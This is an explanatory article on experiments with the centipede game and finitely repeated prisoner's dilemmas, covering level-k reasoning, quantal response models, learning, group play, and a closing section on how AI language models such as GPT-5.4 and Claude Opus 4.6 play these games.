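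McKelvey and Palfrey's students also mostly stopped at node 4 or later, but six of their 29 opening-round games ended at node 2 or 3, where no player stops in the example. McKelvey and Palfrey's model included random errors, which can explain these early stops.

The model has trouble explaining how people played a version of the game that McKelvey, Palfrey and their student Mark Fey tested. Engineering & Science describes this version as starting with two equal pots, with money moving from one to the other after each pass and none being added. A generous player has no reason to pass, because the total never grows and the first split is the fairest. Selfish players therefore have nobody to imitate by passing, yet more than half of the games continued past node 1.

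### Level-k reasoning

In level-k reasoning, each player assumes the opponent reasons one step less than they do. In one common version, a level-0 player chooses at random at each node. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

At node 5, a level-1 first player expects the second player to stop at node 6 with 50 percent probability. This is below the break-even probability, so the first player passes. A level-1 second player stops at node 6, where stopping always pays more. A level-2 first player foresees this and stops at node 5. Repeating this step gives the rest of the table, which follows the general solution in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*.

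| Level | First player plans to stop at | Second player plans to stop at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No node | Node 6 |
| 2 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
| 3 | Node 5 | Node 4 |
| 4 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
| 5 | Node 3 | Node 2 |
| 6 or higher | Node 1 | Node 2 |

A first player needs to be at level 6 to stop at node 1, while most people in experiments with other games seem to be at levels 1 to 3. Players at those levels would end every game at node 4 or later. McKelvey and Palfrey's students did roughly this, except in the six games that ended sooner.

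A player's level doesn't necessarily measure ability, because someone who can reason all the way back to node 1 should still act like a level-2 player against level-1 opponents. Level-k reasoning also doesn't allow for learning during a game, since a player who is sure of the opponent's level never reconsiders it.

*Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* proposes a model that relaxes both assumptions. Each player thinks the opponent may be either a random player or as sophisticated as they are, and updates that belief after each move. A random player passes half the time, so if a sophisticated opponent would stop on the next move, a player gains by passing when the chance of facing a random player is above two in seven.

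Suppose the first player initially thinks the opponent is equally likely to be random or sophisticated, and expects a sophisticated opponent to pass at nodes 2 and 4. A pass at node 2 lowers the chance that the opponent is random to one in three, and another at node 4 lowers it to one in five. The first player now expects the opponent to stop at node 6 with 90 percent probability, so stops at node 5.

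This model can fit both chess studies if the players in Spain and the United States held different beliefs about how many opponents were random. It fits the Spanish laboratory results best when students facing students expect the most random opponents and chess players facing chess players expect the fewest. But these beliefs are estimated from the players' own choices, so a group that stops earlier will automatically appear to expect fewer random opponents. Beliefs could therefore explain the disagreement between the studies, but the fit isn't separate evidence that they do.

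### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their expected payoff more, and they take everyone's mistakes into account. The usual version makes the chance of each choice proportional to e^(λv), where v is the choice's expected payoff and λ measures the players' precision. When λ is zero, players choose at random. As λ grows, their chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

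The example below uses the chess studies' payoffs, with λ set at 0.05 per dollar. The payoff from passing takes into account that both players may make mistakes later.

| Node | Payoff from stopping | Average payoff from passing | Chance of a stop | American chess players who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $26 | 25% | 4% |
| 2 | $8 | $30 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | $16 | $39 | 24% | 19% |
| 4 | $32 | $42 | 38% | 35% |
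| 5 | $64 | $41 | 76% | 59% |
| 6 | $128 | $64 | 96% | 63% |

Passing at node 6 is a mistake that costs a player $64, and only 4 percent of players make it. Passing at node 5 costs about $23, so more players, 24 percent, do it. Passing at node 4 is the better choice if more than one in seven players pass at node 5, so it is better here, as it is at every earlier node. Stopping at node 1 is therefore a mistake in this example.

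The example comes close to the American stopping rate at node 4 but has far too many stops at node 1. Changing the precision λ doesn't solve this, because more than a fifth of first players stop at node 1 at every value. The result differs if players choose a complete plan at the start instead of deciding at each node. The version that Iriberri and colleagues fitted to such plans implies that about 1 percent of first players stop at node 1 in a game with the same proportions.

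Unlike the model with generous players, quantal response equilibrium can also explain why people pass when the total doesn't grow. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey found that it fit the results of both kinds of game. "You don't have to hypothesize altruists," Palfrey told *Engineering & Science*.

### Comparing the explanations

Iriberri and colleagues compared these theories in their 16 versions of the game. In May 2015 they had 151 people in Bilbao choose a plan for each version, with no information about what anyone else had done. They then estimated how many people each theory described best. One column of results assumes that all wrong choices are equally likely, and the other assumes that wrong choices are rarer when they lose the player more.

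| Best description | Share if all errors are equally likely | Share if costly errors are rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops at once | 8% | 11% |
| Level 1 | 31% | 43% |
| Level 2 | 21% | 8% |
| Level 3 | 11% | 6% |
| Quantal response | 27% | 29% |
| Hopes for the best possible outcome | 3% | 3% |

Level-k reasoning described about 60 percent of people under either assumption about errors, and quantal response described most of the others. The division between levels is less certain, since the share at level 2 drops from 21 to 8 percent when the assumption changes. People also often made choices that their assigned types didn't predict. Assuming all errors are equally likely, people classified as level 1 made the predicted choice only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for someone choosing at random.

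When Iriberri and colleagues allowed for mild forms of generosity, they classified about 8 to 10 percent of people as somewhat generous. In one estimate, these people valued a dollar for the opponent at about 22 cents of their own money, less than the 29 cents needed to make someone always pass in the chess studies' game. They behaved almost exactly like selfish players who stop at once.

Iriberri and colleagues also tested the idea that selfish players pass because they expect to meet generous ones. This idea described the behavior of at most 11 percent of people, and only if those people believed that roughly two-thirds of their opponents were generous. McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation required only 5 percent of players to be generous.

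A growing pot didn't always lead people to pass. In McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node game, 4 percent of first players planned to stop at node 1. In another version the pot also grew, but the first player had much less to gain from passing, and 66 percent planned to stop at node 1.

Asking for complete plans may have made people pass for longer. Hu and colleagues had the same people play six centipede games in different ways, and games ended later when players chose one of four plans than when they moved in turn. This may be because people expect some opponents to choose at random. A player who picks one of the four plans at random has a one in four chance of never stopping, compared with one in eight for a player who tosses a coin at each of three nodes. Still, the plans Iriberri and colleagues collected for the two best-known games resembled the choices earlier experimenters had observed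 in live play.

### Asking players what they expect

Experimenters can also ask players what they believe instead of inferring it from their choices. In Wang's three-node game, passing had the higher expected payoff at node 1 if the second player had more than a one-in-three chance of passing next, and at node 2 if the first player had more than a two-in-three chance of passing at node 3. Players made the best choice given their stated beliefs about 80 percent of the time or more, so many had a sensible reason for their choice even when it departed from backward induction.

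Wang's method may have missed some sensible choices. First players could only predict whether their opponent was more likely to stop or pass. A first player who thought the opponent had a 40 percent chance of passing would have had to predict a stop, even though passing was still the first player's better choice.

Wang also asked second players for a new forecast after they saw the first player pass at node 1. They seldom remained certain both that the first player was rational and that the first player considered them rational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theorem about early stopping assumes that players revise their beliefs in a way that Wang's students rarely did.

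In the 2017 experiment, Healy found that people differed widely in how they valued the outcomes and in what they expected. According to Iriberri and colleagues, Healy explained the results much as McKelvey and Palfrey had, by players' uncertainty about what kind of opponent they face.

### Solving the game and predicting the opponent

Backward induction shows what a player should do against an opponent who will reason the same way. To earn the most money, a player also has to know whether the opponent will reason that way. The table shows the average amount a first player would have earned with each plan against the American second players.

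| First player's plan | Levels that choose it | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at node 1 | 6 or higher | $4.00 |
| Stop at node 3 | 4 and 5 | $14.57 |
| Stop at node 5 | 2 and 3 | $39.97 |
| Never stop | 1 | $69.36 |

Plans that require more steps of reasoning would have earned less. The last figure depends on the seven second players who passed at node 6. If all seven had stopped there, never stopping would have earned $21.35, and the best plan would have been to stop at node 5.

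Levitt and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how well people played Race to 100 and what they chose in the centipede game, possibly because Race to 100 measures only the ability to solve a game.

Rampal's experiment with the box of nine items tested both skills in the same people. After practice, nearly all the trained players knew how to win from the safe position, but they gambled on going first more often against newcomers than against each other. The difference was clear in each of the first four rounds after the newcomers arrived.

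Rampal explained the results best by assuming that newcomers saw only a few moves ahead and that trained players knew this. Newcomers made fewer mistakes as the box emptied, which fits limited foresight better than level-k reasoning. Iriberri and colleagues found no such support for limited foresight in the centipede game. People who looked two or three nodes ahead would have made nearly the same choices as level-1 and level-2 players, and level-k reasoning described the actual choices better.

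## Do experience, stakes and reasoning ability make cooperation unravel?

People who play the centipede game repeatedly sometimes stop a little earlier, but in most experiments players are still passing at node 1 by the end. Groups stop sooner than individuals, and people stop sooner when passing adds nothing to the pot. Attributing all of this to "sophistication" conflates seeing the backward-induction solution, expecting the opponent to see it, and caring only about one's own payoff. The evidence links early exit most closely to what players expect of their opponents. Many people who can solve such games pass anyway, and even a completely selfish player should pass if the opponent probably will too.

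### A hundred rounds of practice

If people passed only because they had not yet understood the game, long practice should make them stop. In *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, Nagel and Tang (1998) had 60 students at the University of Bonn play 100 rounds each. Each of the five sessions had six first players and six second players, and a computer re-paired them at random every round.

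The game had 12 nodes but started and ended with the same payoffs as McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node game, so the pot grew by only about 40 percent with each pass. Passing was therefore riskier than in the chess studies. A player who passed once and planned to stop at the next opportunity would gain on average only if the opponent's chance of stopping first was below about 60 percent, compared with 86 percent in the chess studies.

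Both players chose in advance where they would stop, and the earlier choice ended the game. Afterwards they saw only where the game had ended, so a student who stopped first never learned how long the opponent would have waited. The same is true when players move in turn.

| First player's plan | How often students chose it | Average earnings, as a multiple of stopping at node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at node 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
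| Stop at node 3 | 1.6% | 2 |
| Stop at node 5 | 5.4% | 4 |
| Stop at node 7 | 26.1% | 7 |
| Stop at node 9 | 33.1% | 10 |
| Stop at node 11 | 22.5% | 10 |
| Never stop | 10.8% | 9 |

First players almost never chose node 1, and only one of the five sessions had even a slight trend towards earlier stopping. When each plan is matched with all the choices that second players made (last column), stopping at node 9 or 11 earns about ten times as much as stopping at node 1. This may explain the pattern, since a student who learned from results would have kept passing.

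Unravelling is fastest when players agree about where their opponents will stop. If every second player stopped at node 10, first players would do best to stop at node 9. Second players would then do best to stop at node 8, and so on back to the start. But 33 percent of the second players' choices were for node 8, 31 percent for node 10 and 14 percent for node 12. A first player who stops early enough to beat all of them gives up much larger sums from those who stop later.

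Nagel and Tang also found that students changed their plans differently depending on whether they or their opponents had stopped first. A student whose opponent stopped first can see that stopping just before would have paid more, while a student who stopped first may suspect that waiting would have paid more. If players respond to both experiences, their moves toward earlier and later stopping partly cancel out.

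The students played anonymously, but with only six people on each side they kept meeting the same opponents, so some may have passed to keep cooperation going in later rounds. Nagel and Tang doubt that this explains everything. McKelvey and Palfrey's students never met an opponent twice, and none of their six-node sessions had a significant downward trend either.

Westveld and Hoff found a slow trend towards earlier exit in the four-node games, of 0.07 of a node per game. At that rate, play that began halfway between nodes 2 and 3 would take more than 20 games to reach node 1, even if the trend never weakened. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* reports somewhat faster unravelling than in the original experiment. Practice can therefore bring exit forward, but the Bonn students' 100 rounds make it hard to believe that practice alone is enough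 to make cooperation unravel.

### When the players have nothing to gain together

Experience has more effect when the pot doesn't grow. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) tested this version in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*. In it, a selfish first player can gain by passing only if the opponent makes a mistake. According to Iriberri and colleagues, most pairs got past node 1 at first, but play moved closer to backward induction with experience.

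Some of those who passed at first probably had not seen the solution, and others may have been betting that their opponents had not. The later change suggests that people learn something from practice. When the pot grows, they may learn the same thing and still have good reason to pass.

The forecasts in Wang's study support the same conclusion. In each version of the three-node game, 60 students played 15 rounds with changing partners. When the total was fixed, second players became steadily more likely to believe that first players were choosing whatever would earn the most given the first players' own forecasts. When the total grew, second players did not become more likely to believe this over the 15 rounds, perhaps because players suspected that some opponents cared about the combined payoff.

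Iriberri and colleagues had the same people play all 16 versions of the game without learning any results in between. In most versions, few of them stopped at node 1, but they behaved much more as backward induction implies when the total payoff was constant or shrinking. Their reasoning ability can't have changed between versions, but the payoffs did, which changed both the reward for passing and the reasons to expect an opponent to pass.

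Other details of the payoffs matter. In *Competitive centipede games*, Krockow, Pulford and Colman (2015) compared four games that differed in whether the players got anything if nobody stopped, and in how unequal their payoffs were. People passed less when both players would get nothing if nobody stopped, and when the gap between their payoffs was large.

A last payoff of zero makes the final choice obvious, which may help people start reasoning backwards. It also removes any chance that a generous opponent will let the game run to a profitable end. A large gap between the payoffs increases what a player loses when the opponent stops first. Both changes could lead players to stop earlier even if they are no cleverer or more selfish.

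### Larger sums and a third player

For a risk-neutral player, multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the break-even stopping probability. Larger sums could still lead people to stop earlier if they made them more cautious or more careful. In a quantal response equilibrium, multiplying the payoffs by four has the same effect as making the players four times as precise, and very precise players stop at node 1.

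McKelvey and Palfrey's results only weakly support the idea that higher stakes make players stop earlier. Players stopped at node 1 about twice as often in the session with quadrupled payoffs as in the ordinary four-node games, but that session had about 100 games and only about ten first players. One first player who stopped every time would account for ten of its 15 or so exits at node 1. The American chess players, who had ten times as much at stake as the students in the six-node game, rarely stopped at node 1.

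In *Equilibrium play and adaptive learning in a three-person centipede game* (2003), Rapoport, Stein and colleagues combined high stakes with a third player. A third player makes passing riskier even without high stakes, because two opponents must pass before a player gets another turn.

Suppose three people played a game like the chess studies' version, in which the pot doubled with every pass, the player who stopped took 80 percent, and the other two got 10 percent each. Compared with stopping immediately, a player who passes and plans to stop at their next turn gets a quarter as much if the next player stops, half as much if the player after that stops, and eight times as much if both pass. Passing is the better bet only if each opponent has less than a 70 percent chance of stopping. With a single opponent, the threshold is 86 percent. Cooperation can therefore unravel sooner in a larger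 group even if its members are no better at reasoning and no more selfish.

### Why groups stop earlier than individuals

When several people play as one player, they can correct each other's mistakes. In *Individual and Group Decisions in the Centipede Game*, Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2002) compared games between two individuals with games between two groups of three, using both growing and constant pots. Groups stopped significantly earlier than individuals in both of their experiments, but neither fully followed backward induction.

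Better reasoning may not be the only reason groups exit earlier than individuals. In *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, a review of 25 years of research, Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) argue that groups probably understand the rules of a game better. Groups may also expect opponents to be greedier, and their members may encourage each other to put their own side first. The reviewers take the constant-pot results of Bornstein and colleagues as a sign that groups are less altruistic and also make fewer reasoning errors.

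Experiments with other games help separate these causes. In number-guessing contests, where lower guesses usually reflect more steps of reasoning, groups and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but groups chose lower numbers than individuals from the second round on. Groups apparently reasoned no further than individuals at the start but learned faster from other players' choices.

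In the dictator game, one side divides some money and the other has no say, so fear of the opponent can't affect the choice. In one experiment, groups of three gave away less than individuals did, but in another, groups of two gave more. So whether groups are more selfish than individuals seems to depend on the kind of group. The groups of three discussed the choice by computer, which made their members more anonymous.

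In a trust game, by contrast, players' expectations matter. One player sends money, which the experimenter multiplies, and the other decides how much to return. Kugler and colleagues report that groups of three sent less than individuals and also expected less back. This resembles a player stopping early in the centipede game because they expect the opponent to do the same, though few of the experiments in the review measured expectations directly.

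An experiment by Garza, Becker and Kugler tried to separate fear from greed by comparing games where only one of them is a reason to compete. In the Stag Hunt, each side does best when both cooperate, so the only reason to compete is fear that the other side will. In Chicken, each side does best by competing against a cooperator but loses badly if both compete, so the only reason to compete is greed. Groups were more competitive than individuals in both games, by similar amounts. The difference was larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where fear and greed are both reasons to betray the other side. Both are also reasons to stop in the centipede game.

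Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter found that groups reached better outcomes more often than individuals did, and earned more, in games where players do well only by coordinating their choices. Thinking together can improve cooperation when neither side can gain by breaking it off, so the payoffs in the centipede game are probably a major reason groups exit early.

### Reasoning ability and concern for others

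Studies that measure reasoning and cooperation in the same people offer little evidence that better reasoners exit sooner. Among the players who made no errors in Race to 100, all those who chose at node 1 passed, and Go players who were better at logic puzzles cooperated more. Both studies recruited unusual people, so better reasoners might still exit earlier in the wider population.

Reasoning ability also has no effect if players don't use it. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016), in *Exploring cooperation and competition in the Centipede game through verbal protocol analysis*, asked people to think aloud as they played and found little evidence that they reasoned backwards. Players may not mention every thought, but many of those who pass may never have tried backward induction, so a pass is not necessarily a failed attempt at it.

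Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) conclude from a systematic review of centipede experiments that the best explanation for passing is a preference for outcomes that benefit others, or a habit of asking what would be best for the pair. The strongest influences they identify include how much the pair gains from passing, how risky a pass is, the number of players, repetition, whether individuals or groups decide, and social value orientation, which is the weight a person usually gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own.

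Iriberri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since generosity explained very little in their 16 games. Part of the difference may come from the games, which they designed to distinguish generous players from selfish ones who expect the opponent to pass. But they studied only first responses, without feedback, so their results are weaker evidence about motives such as repaying an opponent's earlier kindness.

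Social value orientation is also hard to separate from expectations. People who care about others may assume that their opponents do too, which would give them two reasons to pass. An experimenter would have to measure both a player's generosity and their forecasts, as Healy did, to find out how much each reason contributes.

Selfishness makes early exit more likely, since a selfish player has no reason to pass if they expect the opponent to stop on the next move. But selfishness alone doesn't cause early exit if the opponent will probably pass.

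### Weeks of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Prisoner's dilemmas repeated for a known number of rounds show long-run behavior better, and players can see after each game exactly when the other side defected. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new one.

In repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, the payoffs and the number of rounds significantly affected how much people cooperated at first, although backward induction implies no cooperation in any of these games. Players' expectations about each other can explain such differences. In Kreps and colleagues' model, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray, and if only one betrays, the betrayer gets 1.5 and the other gets −1. A player who expects cooperation to be returned can therefore gain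 more by cooperating over several rounds than by betraying at once.

Suppose a player is choosing between tit-for-tat and constant betrayal, and thinks the opponent is choosing between the same two strategies. In a four-round game, tit-for-tat has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the opponent also chose it is above 29 percent. In an eight-round game, the threshold falls to 13 percent. A longer game has more rounds in which players can gain from cooperating, so people can start cooperating with less confidence in each other.

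Embrey and colleagues found that, with experience, people settled on cooperating until a particular round, as long as the other player did too, and betraying from then on. Once players had established cooperation, the first betrayal came earlier as they gained experience. This happened under every combination of payoffs and game length, so practice pushed play in the direction backward induction implies.

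The payoffs help explain why cooperation can unravel slowly. In an eight-round game against someone who plans to betray only in round 8, a player who also waits until round 8 earns 7. Betraying from round 7 earns 7.5, but betraying from round 6 earns only 6.5. Even a player who can reason all the way back to round 1 therefore gains by betraying one round before the opponent, but not two.

Andrew Mao and colleagues followed this process for much longer in a 2017 experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. The first betrayal came earlier in the game for several days, but its timing stabilized after about a week. About 40 percent of the players were what the researchers called resilient cooperators, who avoided betraying first even when this cost them a significant amount of money.

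After so many games, at least some of these people had probably noticed that they could earn more by betraying sooner, and they seem to have chosen not to. According to Iriberri and colleagues, Embrey and colleagues concluded that cooperative players had only a limited effect on how much people cooperated. But in Mao and colleagues' learning model, a large enough minority of resilient cooperators can permanently stop the unravelling, even if everyone else is selfish.

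The payoffs above show how this could work. Suppose some players, the resilient cooperators, never betray first, and all the others are selfish and betray from the same round. A selfish player who betrays one round earlier gains 0.5 against another selfish player but loses 1 against a resilient cooperator, because the betrayal ends a profitable partnership one round sooner. Once more than a third of the players are resilient cooperators, betraying earlier lowers a selfish player's expected payoff, however well the selfish players understand the game.

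## How do AI language models play the centipede game?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the centipede game in very different ways. Some stop at almost every node, while at least one passes all the way to the end. Even two versions from the same company, less than six months apart, can play quite differently. In repeated games with a known last round, some models betray their partner only in that round, and others often cooperate even then. These experiments give little sign that any model stops or betrays early because it has reasoned back from the end.

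### Eight models and two endings

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a six-node game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and a player who stops takes 75 percent of it. If nobody stops, both players get nothing in one version of the game and split the final pot of 280 points equally in the other.

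| Game ends at | Who stops | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | First player | 30 | 10 |
| Node 2 | Second player | 20 | 60 |
| Node 3 | First player | 90 | 30 |
| Node 4 | Second player | 40 | 120 |
| Node 5 | First player | 150 | 50 |
| Node 6 | Second player | 60 | 180 |
| After node 6 | Nobody | 0 or 140 | 0 or 140 |

Backward induction implies stopping at node 1 in both versions, because the second player gets more by stopping at node 6 than from either ending.

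A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each token it might write next. Saponara and colleagues asked each model to answer X to stop or Y to pass, and took the probabilities of those two answers as its chances of stopping and passing. They asked about each node separately, telling the model that both players had passed until then. The models never played against anyone, but the researchers could measure their choices at every node, including nodes that a model would rarely have reached in a real game.

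Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used only models that let them turn this off, and they did so, so the results show immediate responses. In some prompts they asked the model to choose as a participant in the experiment, and in others they asked it to predict what a human participant would choose.

The human comparison comes from an online experiment with 326 people, reported in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). Each person played one version of the game twice, with different partners. When the game could end with both players getting nothing, the chance that a player would stop rose by about 12 percentage points with each node. When it could end in an equal split, the chance stayed at about 20 percent. People who passed at least once tended to care more about other people's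 payoffs. Scores on a short test of whether people check their first, intuitive answer did not predict how they played.

### What the models chose

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-split version. In the other version, it became likely to stop only in the second half of the game. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, was nearly certain to stop from node 3 on.

Three smaller models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B) stopped with near certainty at most nodes. Most models played both versions much the same way, although the different endings had a large effect on people. Swapping the players' names or the labels of the two choices made little difference.

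GPT-5.1's choices in the equal-split version don't fit a player who cares only about its own points, whatever it expects the opponent to do. At node 6 it passed and got 140 points when it could have taken 180. Some of the American chess players also gave up points by passing at the last node. Passing at node 6 gives the second player 40 fewer points and the first player 80 more, so it makes sense for someone who values a point for the other player more than half as much as a point for themselves. A preference for equal outcomes would also explain it.

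Saponara and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may be less cooperative because OpenAI tried to correct sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They did not test this explanation.

Stopping early did not indicate sophistication among these models. The researchers also gave them the comprehension test from the human experiment, on how many points a player receives after a given series of choices. Most models had more than a 97 percent chance of answering every question correctly. Two of the three models that stopped almost everywhere, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B, had less than a 23 percent chance, as did GPT-5.4 Mini.

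Both GPT models nearly always missed the question about how many points the second player gets after passing at node 2 if the first player then stops. A player needs to know the answer, 30 points, to make a sensible choice at node 2. The third early stopper, Gemma 4 31B, did well on the test, so it may have stopped for better reasons. But its choices alone can't show that it used backward induction, just as stopping at node 1 doesn't measure reasoning in people.

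### What a model would have to expect of its opponent

At node 1 of this game, the break-even stopping probability is about 86 percent, as in the chess studies. Passing becomes riskier as the game goes on because the pot grows by a fixed amount instead of doubling. The break-even probability falls to 67 percent at node 2, 55 percent at node 3 and 46 percent at node 4. At node 5, a selfish player should stop whatever the opponent would do, since stopping pays 150 points and passing pays at most 140.

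Two of the models' patterns look odd given these thresholds. GPT-5.4 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B became less likely to stop at node 4 in both versions, although passing there requires more confidence in the opponent than at any earlier node. GPT-5.1 still passed at node 5 in the equal-split version, where passing would not be profitable however confident the model was in its opponent.

Stopping at node 3 was the better choice for GPT-5.4 against a second copy of itself, but not against people. People in the equal-split version stopped only about 20 percent of the time, so a first player who passed at node 3 and planned to stop at node 5 would have averaged about 128 points from there, compared with 90 for stopping at node 3. A second copy of GPT-5.4 would stop at node 4, leaving a first player who had passed with 40 points.

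The researchers didn't tell the models whether the other player was a person or a model, or ask them what they expected that player to do. A model that stopped early could therefore have expected the other player to stop soon, followed a habit learned in training, or misread the payoffs.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a number-guessing contest for money against other people and against language models. Participants chose lower numbers against the models, mostly because more of them chose zero, the equilibrium answer. The difference came mainly from people who were good at strategic reasoning.

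If people expected a model to follow backward induction in the centipede game too, they would have a reason to stop early. But according to the study's title, people also expect language models to cooperate, which would be a reason to pass. The number-guessing contest can't show which expectation would matter more in a centipede game.

### Telling a model how generous to be

Saponara and colleagues also tested whether they could change a model's play by telling it how much to care about the other player. In the human experiment, each person had made six choices about dividing points with someone else, which gave a social value orientation score in degrees, with higher scores for more generous people. The researchers put one person's choices and score into the prompt, told the model that these were its own preferences, and instructed it to act on them. They did this with 56 different human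 profiles.

Models with more generous profiles were generally less likely to stop. The table uses the curves the researchers fitted to all eight models together in the equal-split version. It compares a score of 8 degrees, typical of someone who keeps as many points as possible, with a score of 37 degrees, typical of someone who shares generously. Both scores were common among the human participants.

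| A player choosing at | Gains by passing if the opponent's chance of stopping next is below | Chance that a model with a selfish profile stops next | Chance that a model with a generous profile stops next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 86% | 52% | 24% |
| Node 2 | 67% | 70% | 35% |
| Node 3 | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| Node 4 | 46% | 75% | 44% |

A selfish player would gain by passing at all four nodes against opponents with the generous profile, though barely at node 4. Against opponents with the selfish profile, the player would clearly gain by passing only at node 1. One sentence about preferences, backed by six example choices, can therefore change the best reply to a model. However, the percentages are averages over eight very different models, and any one of them might stop much more or less often.

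The exception was the last node of the other version, where generous profiles made models slightly more likely to stop. This is sensible because passing there would leave both players with nothing.

The profiles brought the models closer to human behavior, but not very close. In the equal-split version, the average gap between a model's chance of stopping and the human rate at the same node fell from 46 percentage points to 28. In the other version, it fell from 32 to 24, but tossing a coin at every node would still have matched people better than all but two of the models did.

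The models don't seem to have stable preferences of their own that would explain how they play. When the researchers gave them the six dividing choices without any profile, the results changed with the order of the options. GPT-5.4 gave selfish answers when choosing for itself and generous ones when predicting a person's choices. The scores from these choices also did not predict how the models played the centipede game without a profile.

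### The last round of a repeated game

Repeated games with a known end show more clearly whether a player takes the first step of backward induction. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, betrayal earns a selfish player more whatever the other player does, so there is no need to predict the other's move.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, including two centipede games, one with six nodes and one with ten. The paper reports the centipede results only as part of a score for strategic depth, which also covers number-guessing and money-request games. The score rises when a model stops at the solution given by backward induction, even if passing would have earned more. It doesn't show how often any particular model stopped at node 1.

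The models' scores for strategic depth were fairly similar, from 0.54 to 0.90, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso measured cooperation in ten games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and games about contributing to a shared fund.

Cooperation also changed sharply between versions, in both directions. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. The difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in the centipede game is therefore not unusual.

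The prompts told the models how many rounds they would play. The table shows how often some models cooperated in ten-round games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

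According to Affonso, people usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did so more than half the time, at least as often as in round 9. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a betrayal. It seems to have kept treating opponents as they had treated it, even in the last round.

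Affonso suggests that these Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But Affonso acknowledges that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. In a few of the ten games, self-interest could also explain the cooperation. In one of these, players who together take too much from a shared resource all get nothing, so a player can benefit from holding back even in the last round.

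Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 and in none in round 10. Affonso compares this with the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates until doing so no longer benefits them. This doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro could reason back only one step, because the most capable models Affonso tested played only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and never each other. They played each strategy once in each game.

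A selfish player facing tit-for-tat does best by betraying only in the last round. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating in round 9 and betraying in round 10 earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while betraying in both rounds earns 5 + 1 = 6, because tit-for-tat retaliates in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro often cooperated in round 9 and betrayed in round 10, as would a player who understood backward induction perfectly and knew it faced tit-for-tat.

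### When models play each other

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B with each other and with copies of themselves in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They told the models in one version of the prompt that the game would last at least ten rounds, and in the other that it would last exactly ten.

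All five models cooperated in every round when the end of the game was uncertain, and four still did when it was known. The fifth, GPT-5, cooperated until the last round of every game with a known end, then betrayed its opponent.

In the game between two copies of GPT-5, both players therefore betrayed each other in round 10. A player who foresaw this would also have betrayed in round 9. Under the payoffs in Pal and colleagues' main experiment, which match Affonso's, betraying in both rounds would have earned 5 + 1 = 6 points instead of 3 + 1 = 4. GPT-5 chose the higher-scoring move in the last round, but there is no sign that it reasoned backward from that round.

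The other four models passed up a guaranteed gain in the last round, although the experiment may not have given them much reason to take it. In a separate test with no stated last round, Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then almost always betrayed. A model that cooperates to the end may be able to work out that betrayal earns more points without treating its own points as the only goal.

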